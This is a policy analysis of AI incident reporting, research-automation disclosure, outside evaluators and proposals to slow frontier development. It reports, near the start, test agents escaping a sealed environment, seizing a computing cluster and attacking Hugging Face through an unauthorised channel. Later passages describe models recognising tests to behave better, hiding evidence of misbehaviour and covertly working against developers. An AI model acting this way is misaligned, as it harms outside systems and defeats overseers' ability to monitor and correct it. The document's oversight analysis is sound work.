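In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of unreleased models in what should have been a sealed environment. Many copies of the models, working as agents, broke out, took over an OpenAI computing cluster and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face. An August investigation by METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the test was scored.

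The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its August technical report. Counting from 20 July, the deadlines would have been as follows.

| Rule | Deadline | Did OpenAI have to report? |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | 23 July | No, the law was not in force; its definition would probably have excluded the attack anyway |
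| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | 25 July | Probably not, if the models were only prototypes |
| California's SB 53 | 4 August | Probably not |

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical incident. Two require death or bodily injury, one after someone tampers with or steals a model's weights and the other after a developer loses control of a model. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, and nothing on that scale happened in July.

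The remaining kind, which comes closer, applies when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents got round its controls, but the company could argue that they hadn't deceived anyone, or that the attack didn't show a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Institute for Progress concludes that neither SB 53 nor RAISE would have required disclosure. That seems the likelier reading, though a prosecutor could contest it under this definition.

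In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill with a wider rule, which also covered a model acting without a user's request and critical failures of a developer's controls, if these gave evidence of an increased risk of severe harm. The final law follows California's narrower definition. The EU Act has a different gap because it excludes models that a company uses for research or prototyping before putting them on the market. OpenAI has described one of the models as a prototype never meant for release.

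California's other requirements might have given officials some information about the July attack. OpenAI's framework had to explain how the company manages models that evade oversight, and its next summary of internal risks might have mentioned the attack. But the summary covers the company's assessments and doesn't have to describe each incident, so officials could have received it in the autumn without learning what happened.

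A more useful rule would require a report whenever a model enters an outside computer system without permission, whatever the damage. Lawyers already know how to apply "unauthorised access", and the rule would cover failures that come before a catastrophe. It should exempt tests that the system's owner has agreed to. It could require quick notice of actual break-ins but only a quarterly list of minor lapses, so that officials don't have to deal with a stream of trivial reports.

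One of those minor lapses came to light in the autumn. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reported that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. No one was hurt, so the case would fall far short of California's definition. But as in OpenAI's case, agents under test were acting on real systems outside the company.

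The Trump administration, despite its dislike of binding rules, is now considering mandatory incident reports. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads a White House task force with 120 days from early October to make recommendations. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* describes plans for early warnings to the government of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". (A jailbreak is a trick that makes a model ignore its safeguards.)

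If a reporting deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, slow discovery delays the report. The July attack exposed this weakness. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only a week after it ended, when the victim had already gone public. A developer that monitors its models badly discovers less and so reports less. OpenAI has itself called for a duty to monitor models during training and testing for signs that they could break through security controls, according to The AI Report's newsletter article *OpenAI pushes for tougher AI laws*. Large developers could afford this monitoring more easily than small ones, but without the duty, an incident-reporting law favours companies that don't monitor their models.

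### Reporting on automation itself

Incident reports would not show whether AI research was speeding up. Institute for Progress lists five categories of information that would help governments and the public follow it:

1. general AI capabilities and the science behind them, such as how much progress comes from more compute and how much from better methods;
2. skills that matter for AI research, such as writing code, designing experiments and managing projects;
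3. what each company is doing, including the tasks it gives to AI, how often people review them, how it divides its compute, and how far its internal models are ahead of its public ones;
4. how companies manage the risks of automated research, and what incidents it has caused;
5. model behaviour specifications, the documents that set out the principles a company trains its models to follow.

The institute wants companies to publish the first three voluntarily and opposes requiring them to do so by law. It wants Congress to require disclosure of the fourth and fifth. Risk frameworks and behaviour specifications would be public, while incident reports would go to the government. The institute also wants Congress to strengthen whistleblower protection.

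This arrangement lets companies decide whether to disclose the most important facts. Category 3 would show whether people are still checking the research and how much of it AI does without them, but a company has most reason to hide this information if it is embarrassing. Voluntary publication also lets each company choose measures that make it look good and change them when they no longer do. One company's figure for the share of code written by AI can't be compared with another's figure for the number of experiments it runs.

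In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The group's August blueprint describes such a scheme in detail, borrowing from the reports that publicly traded companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Developers would file every quarter, and also within four business days of discovering a material change in how far they have automated research.

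The August filings would focus on figures an auditor can check, such as the share of compute that goes to autonomous work and the share of AI output that a person examines. Estimates of how many hours of human work the AI had replaced are hard to verify, so they would only supplement these figures. Most of each filing would be confidential. The public would get summaries about safety, testing and oversight, and the government would publish periodic reports combining the companies' figures.

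Mandatory confidential filing is the better approach for category 3 because it gives officials comparable figures without making companies show their research plans to competitors. The institute's argument for public access has merit, though, because outside researchers may notice things that a small government office misses, and an administration can easily ignore confidential warnings. Publishing the combined figures helps, but with only five to ten companies included, rivals may be able to work out one another's numbers.

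### Secrets, security and paperwork

Some of this information is less sensitive than companies may claim. The Institute for Progress thinks most frontier developers in the United States and China already understand the general science, so publishing it would change little. It accepts that some details of a new breakthrough should stay private.

Even if developers file confidentially, a government office that held all their research results would be an excellent target for foreign spies, who could steal everything from one place. The best protection is to collect less. A filing can report, for example, that agents used 40% of a company's research compute and that people examined 5% of the resulting code changes, without describing any experiments. The regulator can ask for more if the numbers change sharply. Americans for Responsible Innovation would also exempt trade secrets from freedom-of-information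 requests, which would keep competitors from getting them that way but would not prevent theft.

Reporting requirements burden small companies most. If reporting takes six specialists and costs $3 million a year, it adds 3% to the spending of a developer that spends $100 million on training, but only 0.06% for one that spends $5 billion. This fixed cost is a strong reason to set the threshold high and to accept reports that a company has already prepared for another government. It does little to justify exempting the largest developers, which must keep most of these records anyway to manage their chips and staff.

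The government would learn from quarterly figures how quickly automation was spreading and whether human review was keeping up. It would also have the baseline it needs to distinguish a sudden acceleration from an ordinary good quarter. The figures would not show whether a particular model was dangerous, and they would not have predicted the attack on Hugging Face. However, a low rate of human review might have prompted officials to ask how OpenAI supervised its agents.

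Uniform figures can also mislead. Once companies know that a regulator watches the share of work that people review, some will make the reviews shorter. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes punishing knowingly false filings, protecting companies that correct honest mistakes, and never penalising a truthful disclosure by itself. These are good incentives, but the developer still does the measuring, and a regulator that sees only the filing can't tell whether the reviews were careful or cursory.

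## Testing and inspection by outsiders

Outsiders have to examine a developer's models and records and interview its staff to check whether its filings are accurate. These outsiders could be government testers, licensed private auditors, embedded evaluators or a government-supervised industry body. American developers can currently refuse all of them because no federal law gives anyone a routine right to inspect an unreleased model.

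| | Government testers | Licensed auditors | Embedded evaluators | Industry body on the FINRA model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Whatever the developer offers; in the EU, what the Commission demands | Records and controls, as the law specifies | Internal models, data and staff, with exceptions | Records and staff of every member |
| Timing | Mostly just before release | Once a year in Illinois | During training and internal use | Regular examinations |
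| Who pays | Taxpayers | The developer | Donors or the developer | Members, through fees |
| Who sees the results | Officials and the developer; the public may get a report | The developer's board, and others if the law says so | The public, after redactions | The body and the agency above it |
| After a bad finding | US and UK testers can only advise; the EU can restrict a model and fine its provider | A regulator has to act on it | The evaluator can publish it | Fines, suspension or expulsion |

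### Government testers

CAISI began under the Biden administration as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2024 it joined its British counterpart, now the AI Security Institute, to test an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Anthropic took part voluntarily. The model completed 90% of the non-expert hacking tasks and 36% of the apprentice-level ones, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. Jailbreaks also got the model to give answers it should have refused. The institutes published these results in November, about four weeks after Anthropic released the model, and neither could have required the company to fix anything.

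Trump's order of June 2026 set up government scrutiny of frontier models before public release, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains, but kept testing voluntary. Fortune reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. Officials elsewhere in the government can respond to a worrying test result with export controls, but no statute specifies when they should.

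CAISI is small for this work. Early in 2026 Congress set aside up to $10 million for it, and it had a few dozen staff at most. The Institute for Progress has proposed giving it 184 staff and at least $84 million a year, which would raise its budget more than eightfold. The proposed budget comes to about $457,000 per employee, which would have to cover computing power as well as salaries. CAISI would then roughly match the British institute in size, which has more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year.

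Government testers can use classified information about weapons and cyberattacks that private evaluators rarely see, and they don't depend on the developer for money. But they usually get access to a model only after the developer has started using it internally, and they see only what the developer chooses to show them.

The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a provider and, if these aren't enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider must then give access to the model, which can include its source code. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its panel of scientists.

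If the Commission finds a serious problem, it can require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of $40 billion could owe up to $1.2 billion. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing access to the model.

Unlike CAISI or the British institute, the Commission can require access to a frontier model and act on what it finds. It has no such power over the unreleased prototypes that the Act exempts, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

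### Auditors and the White House accord

The White House accord of September 2026 calls for four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" then checks the monitoring again, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

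Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls that work as designed would pass. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The accord leaves standards to regular meetings among the companies and doesn't require them to show an audit report to the government or the public.

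The companies' deadline for hiring auditors is 31 December, a month before their deadline for minimum standards. They will therefore choose auditors before the standards for judging their controls are settled. The gap does little harm in itself, since a serious audit takes more than a month, but a company could use it to pick a firm that suits the standards it hopes for.

A signatory that misses either deadline breaks no law. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding", his adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". According to the accord's text, Congress may one day turn the steps into law.

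Illinois has already done so in part, by making annual audits compulsory from 2028. California will soon begin to designate and oversee organisations that verify AI risks, as Ramzanali and Lenhart note. Illinois also needs a way to approve auditors, because compulsory audits achieve little if anybody can call themselves an auditor. California needs to require developers to use the organisations it approves, or its approvals will have little effect.

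### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator can observe a model during development and question the engineers, while an annual auditor mostly reads what the company has already written down. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they could check whether it kept its safety promises, report incidents and examine its training methods. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators station inside some banks. The comparison makes the scheme sound stronger than it is, because bank supervisors work for the government and a bank can't remove them.

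Altman promised the same access at OpenAI. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still bargaining for strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators might pass trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this account didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports.

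On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Other evaluators get less. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers:

1. evaluators make a narrow investigation and need Anthropic's approval to publish;
2. they receive more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can redact parts of the report;
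3. they have employee-like access, with similar publication rights to the second tier.

METR is in the third tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with an agreement with four assessors. The same week, California sued the company over what the state's attorney general counted as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes each firm's work. Apollo Research will look for models that covertly work against their developers. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse the internal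 workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Length | Continuing | Four months |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, data and staff, chosen to fit each question |
| Stated limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Access only within an agreed scope |
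| Company's control over reports | Narrow redactions, no veto over findings | Redactions of confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Can the evaluator disclose these limits? | Yes | Yes |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the pilot at OpenAI "appears much more restrictive" than the employee-level access Altman promised. thezvi agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though he praises the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced the company to invite them. The most troubling term he describes is that Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An engineer's warning could therefore stay private if no document backs it up. Apollo is at least allowed to say that OpenAI declined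 to confirm something, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement.

### What deep access found

METR had already studied Anthropic's internal data in a project separate from the embedded team. From mid-August to late October, it examined records and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI.

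The estimate rests partly on an index of benchmark scores, which had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It also rests on weaker evidence, including informal polls and interviews in which staff who used the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and a figure that high is hard to reconcile with a doubling in overall progress unless much of the extra work adds little.

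METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private version and other internal data. It found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This is the best evidence so far that outside access is worthwhile, because a quarterly filing written by the company would not have revealed the understatement.

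However, readers can't check the reasoning. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclose that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but thought that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

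He has a point that publishing a detailed account of how to accelerate AI research could undermine safety. But the argument applies only to publication. A government office with proper security could read the full report without revealing the methods to others, though no office currently has the right to read it.

Nothing had to happen after the report came out, either. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood and take new safety steps. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR could publish that finding, but it couldn't make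 the company act on it.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would cover testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. The legislation would bind Amodei's own company, but also competitors that have so far given outsiders less access.

### An industry body on the FINRA model

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, is a private organisation that polices American securities brokers. Brokers who deal with the public must join it, pay its fees and let its examiners in. It can fine, suspend or expel them. In the summer of 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI. Other executives whose businesses it might regulate were divided. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told Trump that a national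 AI regulator would be a mistake.

A body funded by fees has practical advantages. It can pay experts more than the civil service does, keep its staff when Congress fails to pass a budget, and rewrite a test in weeks. Expulsion is also a real penalty if companies must be members to do business.

But FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and can overturn its decisions. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling one firm before the Commission had reviewed the case, reasoning that a private body probably can't wield that much government power unsupervised. AI has no comparable body of law or agency. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, sees little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with that backing, and expects an AI version without an agency behind it to do worse.

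An AI body would also depend more on each member than FINRA does. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can punish one without worrying about losing income. An AI body might have between five and ten, and one of the largest could cripple it by threatening to stop cooperating. The same few companies would also be writing rules for their future competitors. A FINRA for AI could do much of the daily work of inspection once Congress has passed a law and given an agency the job of supervising it. Before that, it would have a larger staff than the White House accord but no more legal authority.

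### When the developer picks its examiner

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and approved accounts that hid Enron's debts. Boeing controlled the salaries of the people who certified its aircraft, which put similar pressure on them. The outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI may well resist such pressure, but both companies choose their evaluators, and Reuters saw a contract that required evaluators to get consent before publishing confidential information. Ramzanali and Lenhart write that a draft bill from Anthropic would also let developers pay the evaluators who check their models. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of the bill.

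How auditors are paid is the easiest part to change, and good evidence shows that changing it works. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. In an experiment that began in 2009, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal standard, and the factories then polluted less.

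A government could do the same for AI with a levy. If seven developers each spent $5 billion a year and paid 0.25% of it, the fund would receive $87.5 million, slightly more than the budget proposed for CAISI. Random assignment would be harder while only a handful of organisations can do the work competently, but central payment and rechecking don't require many organisations.

METR tries to stay independent by refusing payment and relying on donations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. That is sensible, but a nonprofit with no shares or fees still loses its access if the developer stops inviting it. In an open letter that RBC-Ukraine reported in October, more than 200 researchers asked for broad access and protection against retaliation,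 but only a law could guarantee either.

A developer can also influence an outside report without vetoing it. According to the same report, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the outside report on the Hugging Face attack before publication. The researchers said their main conclusions were intact. A simple precaution would be to file the evaluators' original draft with a regulator before the company sees it.

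### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a factory whose smoke is being measured, a language model may recognise that it is being inspected. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 with the help of Apollo Research and the British institute, the model showed signs of recognising that it was being tested in about 13% of the runs by an automated tester. G4Media's *„Cred că mă testați”*, a Romanian account of reporting by The Guardian, quotes the model telling the testers that it thought they were testing it and would prefer them to be honest about that. A model that notices a test and behaves well without mentioning it is more worrying than one that complains.

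Suppose a model breaks its rules in 2% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. In 1,000 tests, inspectors will see about two violations instead of 20 and estimate the rate at 0.2%. Running more tests of the same kind will make them more confident in that wrong estimate.

More realistic tests help, as Anthropic concluded, but a capable model may learn to spot those too. Inspectors can also use evidence that doesn't depend on fooling the model. Apollo's work at OpenAI includes checking whether training rewarded subversion and whether models attempted it during ordinary internal use. Goodfire looks for signs inside the network. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, produced in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, drew on the models' raw chains of thought, the text a model writes to work through a problem before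 it answers.

All these methods need access that a government tester with a few weeks before release doesn't normally get, and a sufficiently capable model could defeat any of them. METR warned in October that AI systems were starting to hide evidence of misbehaviour, and wants developers to protect their monitoring tools as closely as other critical security systems. An inspector can report that several independent kinds of evidence support the same conclusion, which is weaker than a certificate of safety but much stronger than a test score.

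### Results that go out of date

Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. At that pace, a developer would complete about nine models between annual audits, and an auditor's findings on any one of them would soon be out of date. Even during a four-month assessment like Apollo's, newer models could replace the ones being assessed.

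Annual audits are useful for things that change slowly, such as who can copy a model's weights, whether staff can report problems safely, and whether the company follows its own procedures. Capability tests need a different timetable. A law could require a new test whenever a developer finishes a model that is clearly more capable than its last, or starts using it to direct research with less human supervision. Embedded evaluators could carry out the first checks immediately because they would already have access and know the systems. Without them, negotiating the terms of an inspection could take so long that the developer finishes its next model first.

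### Too few experts

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects METR's team of six to spend most of its time just keeping up with internal documents, and notes that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. He is right that six people can't cover everything, but they can cover a few questions well, as METR did in its work on acceleration. That is useful as long as nobody takes their silence on other questions as approval.

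The shortage is partly the result of secrecy. One measure the companies discussed would bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. OpenAI's terms also include a cooling-off period, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Such rules serve the fair aim of protecting trade secrets, but they mean each developer needs its own experts. METR, which now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, would have to keep separate teams.

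Industry funding for evaluation is arriving faster than government funding. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Together, that is about $400 million a year, nearly five times what the Institute for Progress wants for CAISI. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it isn't a disinterested examiner. If most of the people who understand frontier models work for developers or their commercial partners, a regulator will struggle even to judge whether an audit was any good.

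The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports mandatory audits for all frontier developers, WPXI reports. A legal requirement would create steady demand for auditors and encourage people to train, but training enough of them would take years. Until then, a government would do better to inspect the few largest developers thoroughly than to send understaffed teams to all of them. It would also have to pay for the evaluators' security. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which gave access only to public models. An evaluator with employee-level access at two frontier developers is a far more valuable target.

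## Ways to slow development

An inspector who finds a developer's research running ahead of its safety work can report the problem but can't make the company slow down. A government could force it to slow down by limiting its computing power, its use of its newest models or the risk it may take. The most detailed proposals come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call their ideas tentative, having spent about a week on them after the employees' letter appeared. Anthropic is already trying a mild version of one of the proposals on itself.

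Most of these limits respond to a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Some would impose very little burden if the loop turned out to be weak, while others would be burdensome either way. The choice between them therefore depends a good deal on how strong the loop is.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of model improvement had roughly doubled is the best evidence so far, but the estimate is rough. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Other analyses of the same benchmark scores give speedups from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

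The scores may also exaggerate the improvement in messier work because they come from tasks whose answers are easy to check, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a normal pace look fast.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. AI contributed mainly as an assistant to human researchers. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that AI alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next year, though it had little confidence in that finding because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study.

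Evidence of acceleration from outside Anthropic is weaker. The Institute for Progress notes that, as of August, Epoch AI's benchmarking showed no recent speed-up. Thezvi, who thinks the acceleration is real, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise the same rate of progress as before. The steeper trend appears only when METR includes Anthropic's unreleased models, which outsiders can't test.

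Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, based his estimate on the amount of code Anthropic's contributors merged per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Even if he is right, doubling researchers' output may not double the pace of progress, because they also need chips to run experiments.

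It is less clear whether the loop could sustain itself without people. Each improvement in AI software tends to make the next one harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares how fast the software improves with how fast research effort must grow to keep it improving. If the software improves faster, the AI systems doing the research supply more effort than the next step requires, and progress accelerates. Progress gradually slows if the software improves more slowly than the required effort grows. Forethought thinks that acceleration is more likely and that full automation could produce dramatically better systems within months on the same chips. It expects some slowing because a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once and training each new model can take months.

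AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic, by anywhere from a modest amount to a factor of two or more. Nobody has shown that AI could keep improving AI without human researchers, and one company's redacted data are weak evidence about other companies.

### A temporary pause

The simplest tool is a temporary ban on making frontier models more capable, including models that companies use only internally. Customers could keep using the models they already have. Lifland and colleagues suggest that a government could enforce the ban by requiring companies to spend all their compute on inference (running trained models to answer requests) for outside customers. Auditors would then treat any large training run as a violation, without having to judge its purpose.

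This is easier to check than most rules about AI. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things outsiders can verify now or in the near future. Auditors would still need the company's records of how it used its chips, and would have to look for chips it had rented elsewhere. A developer could also make its existing models more useful without training them further, by giving them better software tools or more time to reason.

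A complete pause would stop work on models that might help medicine or science as well as on dangerous ones, and a rule that reserves every chip for customers would leave none for safety research. Developers could also keep designing experiments and buying chips during the pause, then make a sudden leap when it ended. Lifland and colleagues see a pause as a stopgap until the government is ready to enforce rules that let training resume, and they would skip it if dangerous capabilities seemed far enough away.

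They also believe the US government could require such a pause today with almost no further preparation. That may be true on the technical side, but readers commenting on the AI Futures Project post pointed out that no federal statute mentions training runs or compute shares. One expected a new law and its rules to take four to six years. Another replied that Congress passed emergency laws within days after the September 11 attacks and during the pandemic. Congress moved that fast only after disaster had struck, so the exchange mainly supports drafting a law beforehand. The draft should include an end date, since the gain-of-function pause of 2014 had none and lasted more than three years.

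Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and may extend the delay if its safety work isn't far enough along. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei said the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that more than 100 technical staff are moving to alignment, security and safeguards, and that dozens had already moved. A delay can evidently free people for safety work. It is harder to tell how much safer this one made the company, because many of the 18,000 issues could be trivial.

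Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI's benefits are large. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

### Compute for customers and published safety work

A government could limit the compute available for research instead of stopping the research. Lifland and colleagues suggest that a developer might have to devote at least 70% of its compute to inference for outside customers and at least 25% to safety work that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for everything else.

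The size of the cut depends on how the developer used its chips before. A hypothetical developer might have 100,000 chips and use half of them for research into better models. Under the rule, 70,000 chips would go to serving customers, 25,000 to published safety work, and at most 5,000 to capability research, down at least tenfold from 50,000.

Progress would probably slow by less than a factor of ten, because researchers would drop their least promising experiments first. The effect would also fade. If the developer's stock of chips triples every year and the compute needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, the rate Epoch AI estimated in 2024, the developer could do as much with 5% of its chips after about 13 months as it does with 50% today. Catching up would take longer if the cut also slowed the discovery of more efficient methods. Lifland and colleagues expect the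 government to measure capabilities and adjust the shares, using a combined benchmark score that includes some private tests so that companies can't train for them.

Auditors would check the shares from inside the company. They would also check that the company had published all the code and results, but they would not have to decide whether a project counted as safety or capability research. That is often impossible, because a technique for making a model follow instructions also makes it a better product. A developer that used the 25% for capability research would be giving its discoveries to competitors, and outsiders could spot the worst abuses.

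However, publication could spread useful methods to developers in other countries, and some safety work should stay secret, such as tests of whether a model can help design a pathogen. Lifland and colleagues allow limited exceptions, but a company would have a strong incentive to claim more.

Developers could also inflate the customers' share. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord distinguishes inference for outside users from inference inside a laboratory as part of training. Chips look much the same doing either, so auditors would have to trace who received each answer. Two developers could even buy each other's services, use them for research, and both count the sales as external. A rule would have to exclude sales to other frontier developers and to companies they control.

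Existing users would fare best under this tool. If the hypothetical developer had previously allocated 40,000 chips to customers, it would now allocate 70,000, and prices would probably fall. But a start-up with no customers could meet the 70% minimum only by renting out or giving away most of its chips. The rule would therefore favour established companies unless it let new ones meet the minimum gradually.

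### Waiting periods and minimum ages

As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for capability research. Safety and security work can continue during the wait. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days for models with significantly greater capabilities, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Lifland and colleagues would go further and let companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

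The delay this causes is shorter than the wait itself, because researchers carry on with the old model. The following arithmetic is an illustration with invented speeds, not a forecast by Amodei or Anthropic. Suppose researchers work at speed a with the old model and at speed b with the new one. During a wait of w days they complete a × w units of work instead of b × w. They catch up at the new speed, which takes (b − a) × w / b days. The delay to the next model is therefore

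delay = w × (1 − a/b).

Suppose a project takes 120 days with the old model and 60 with the new one, so that b = 2a. With a 90-day wait, the researchers finish three-quarters of the project using the old model, and the last quarter takes 15 days with the new one. The project takes 105 days instead of 60, a delay of 45 days. The formula holds as long as the wait ends before the old model could have finished the whole project.

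| Research speed with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times the old speed | 1.3 days | 8 days |
| 1.5 times | 5 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 45 days |
| 4 times | 10.5 days | 67.5 days |

The rule has the most effect when each model is a big improvement on the last, which is when a runaway loop is most likely. When new models barely speed up research, developers lose little by using the old one. The rule also slows the loop, because a model that finished training on Monday could otherwise be improving its successor on Tuesday. With a 90-day wait, every model used in research is at least 90 days old, however quickly new ones appear.

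For now, the figures near the top of the table look more realistic. If AI caused 80% of the increase in Anthropic's pace from 1 to 1.9, it raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7 in a year. If six new models contributed equally to that, each made research slightly less than 10% faster. In informal polls, staff reported a twelvefold gain in productivity, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. That suggests a much stronger effect, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because one person's productivity is not the same as a company's progress.

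Both estimates assume that the quality of the model determines the speed of research. But researchers spend part of each cycle waiting for chips to finish a training run, which a better assistant can't shorten much. If the waiting period overlaps with such a run, the delay will be smaller than the table shows.

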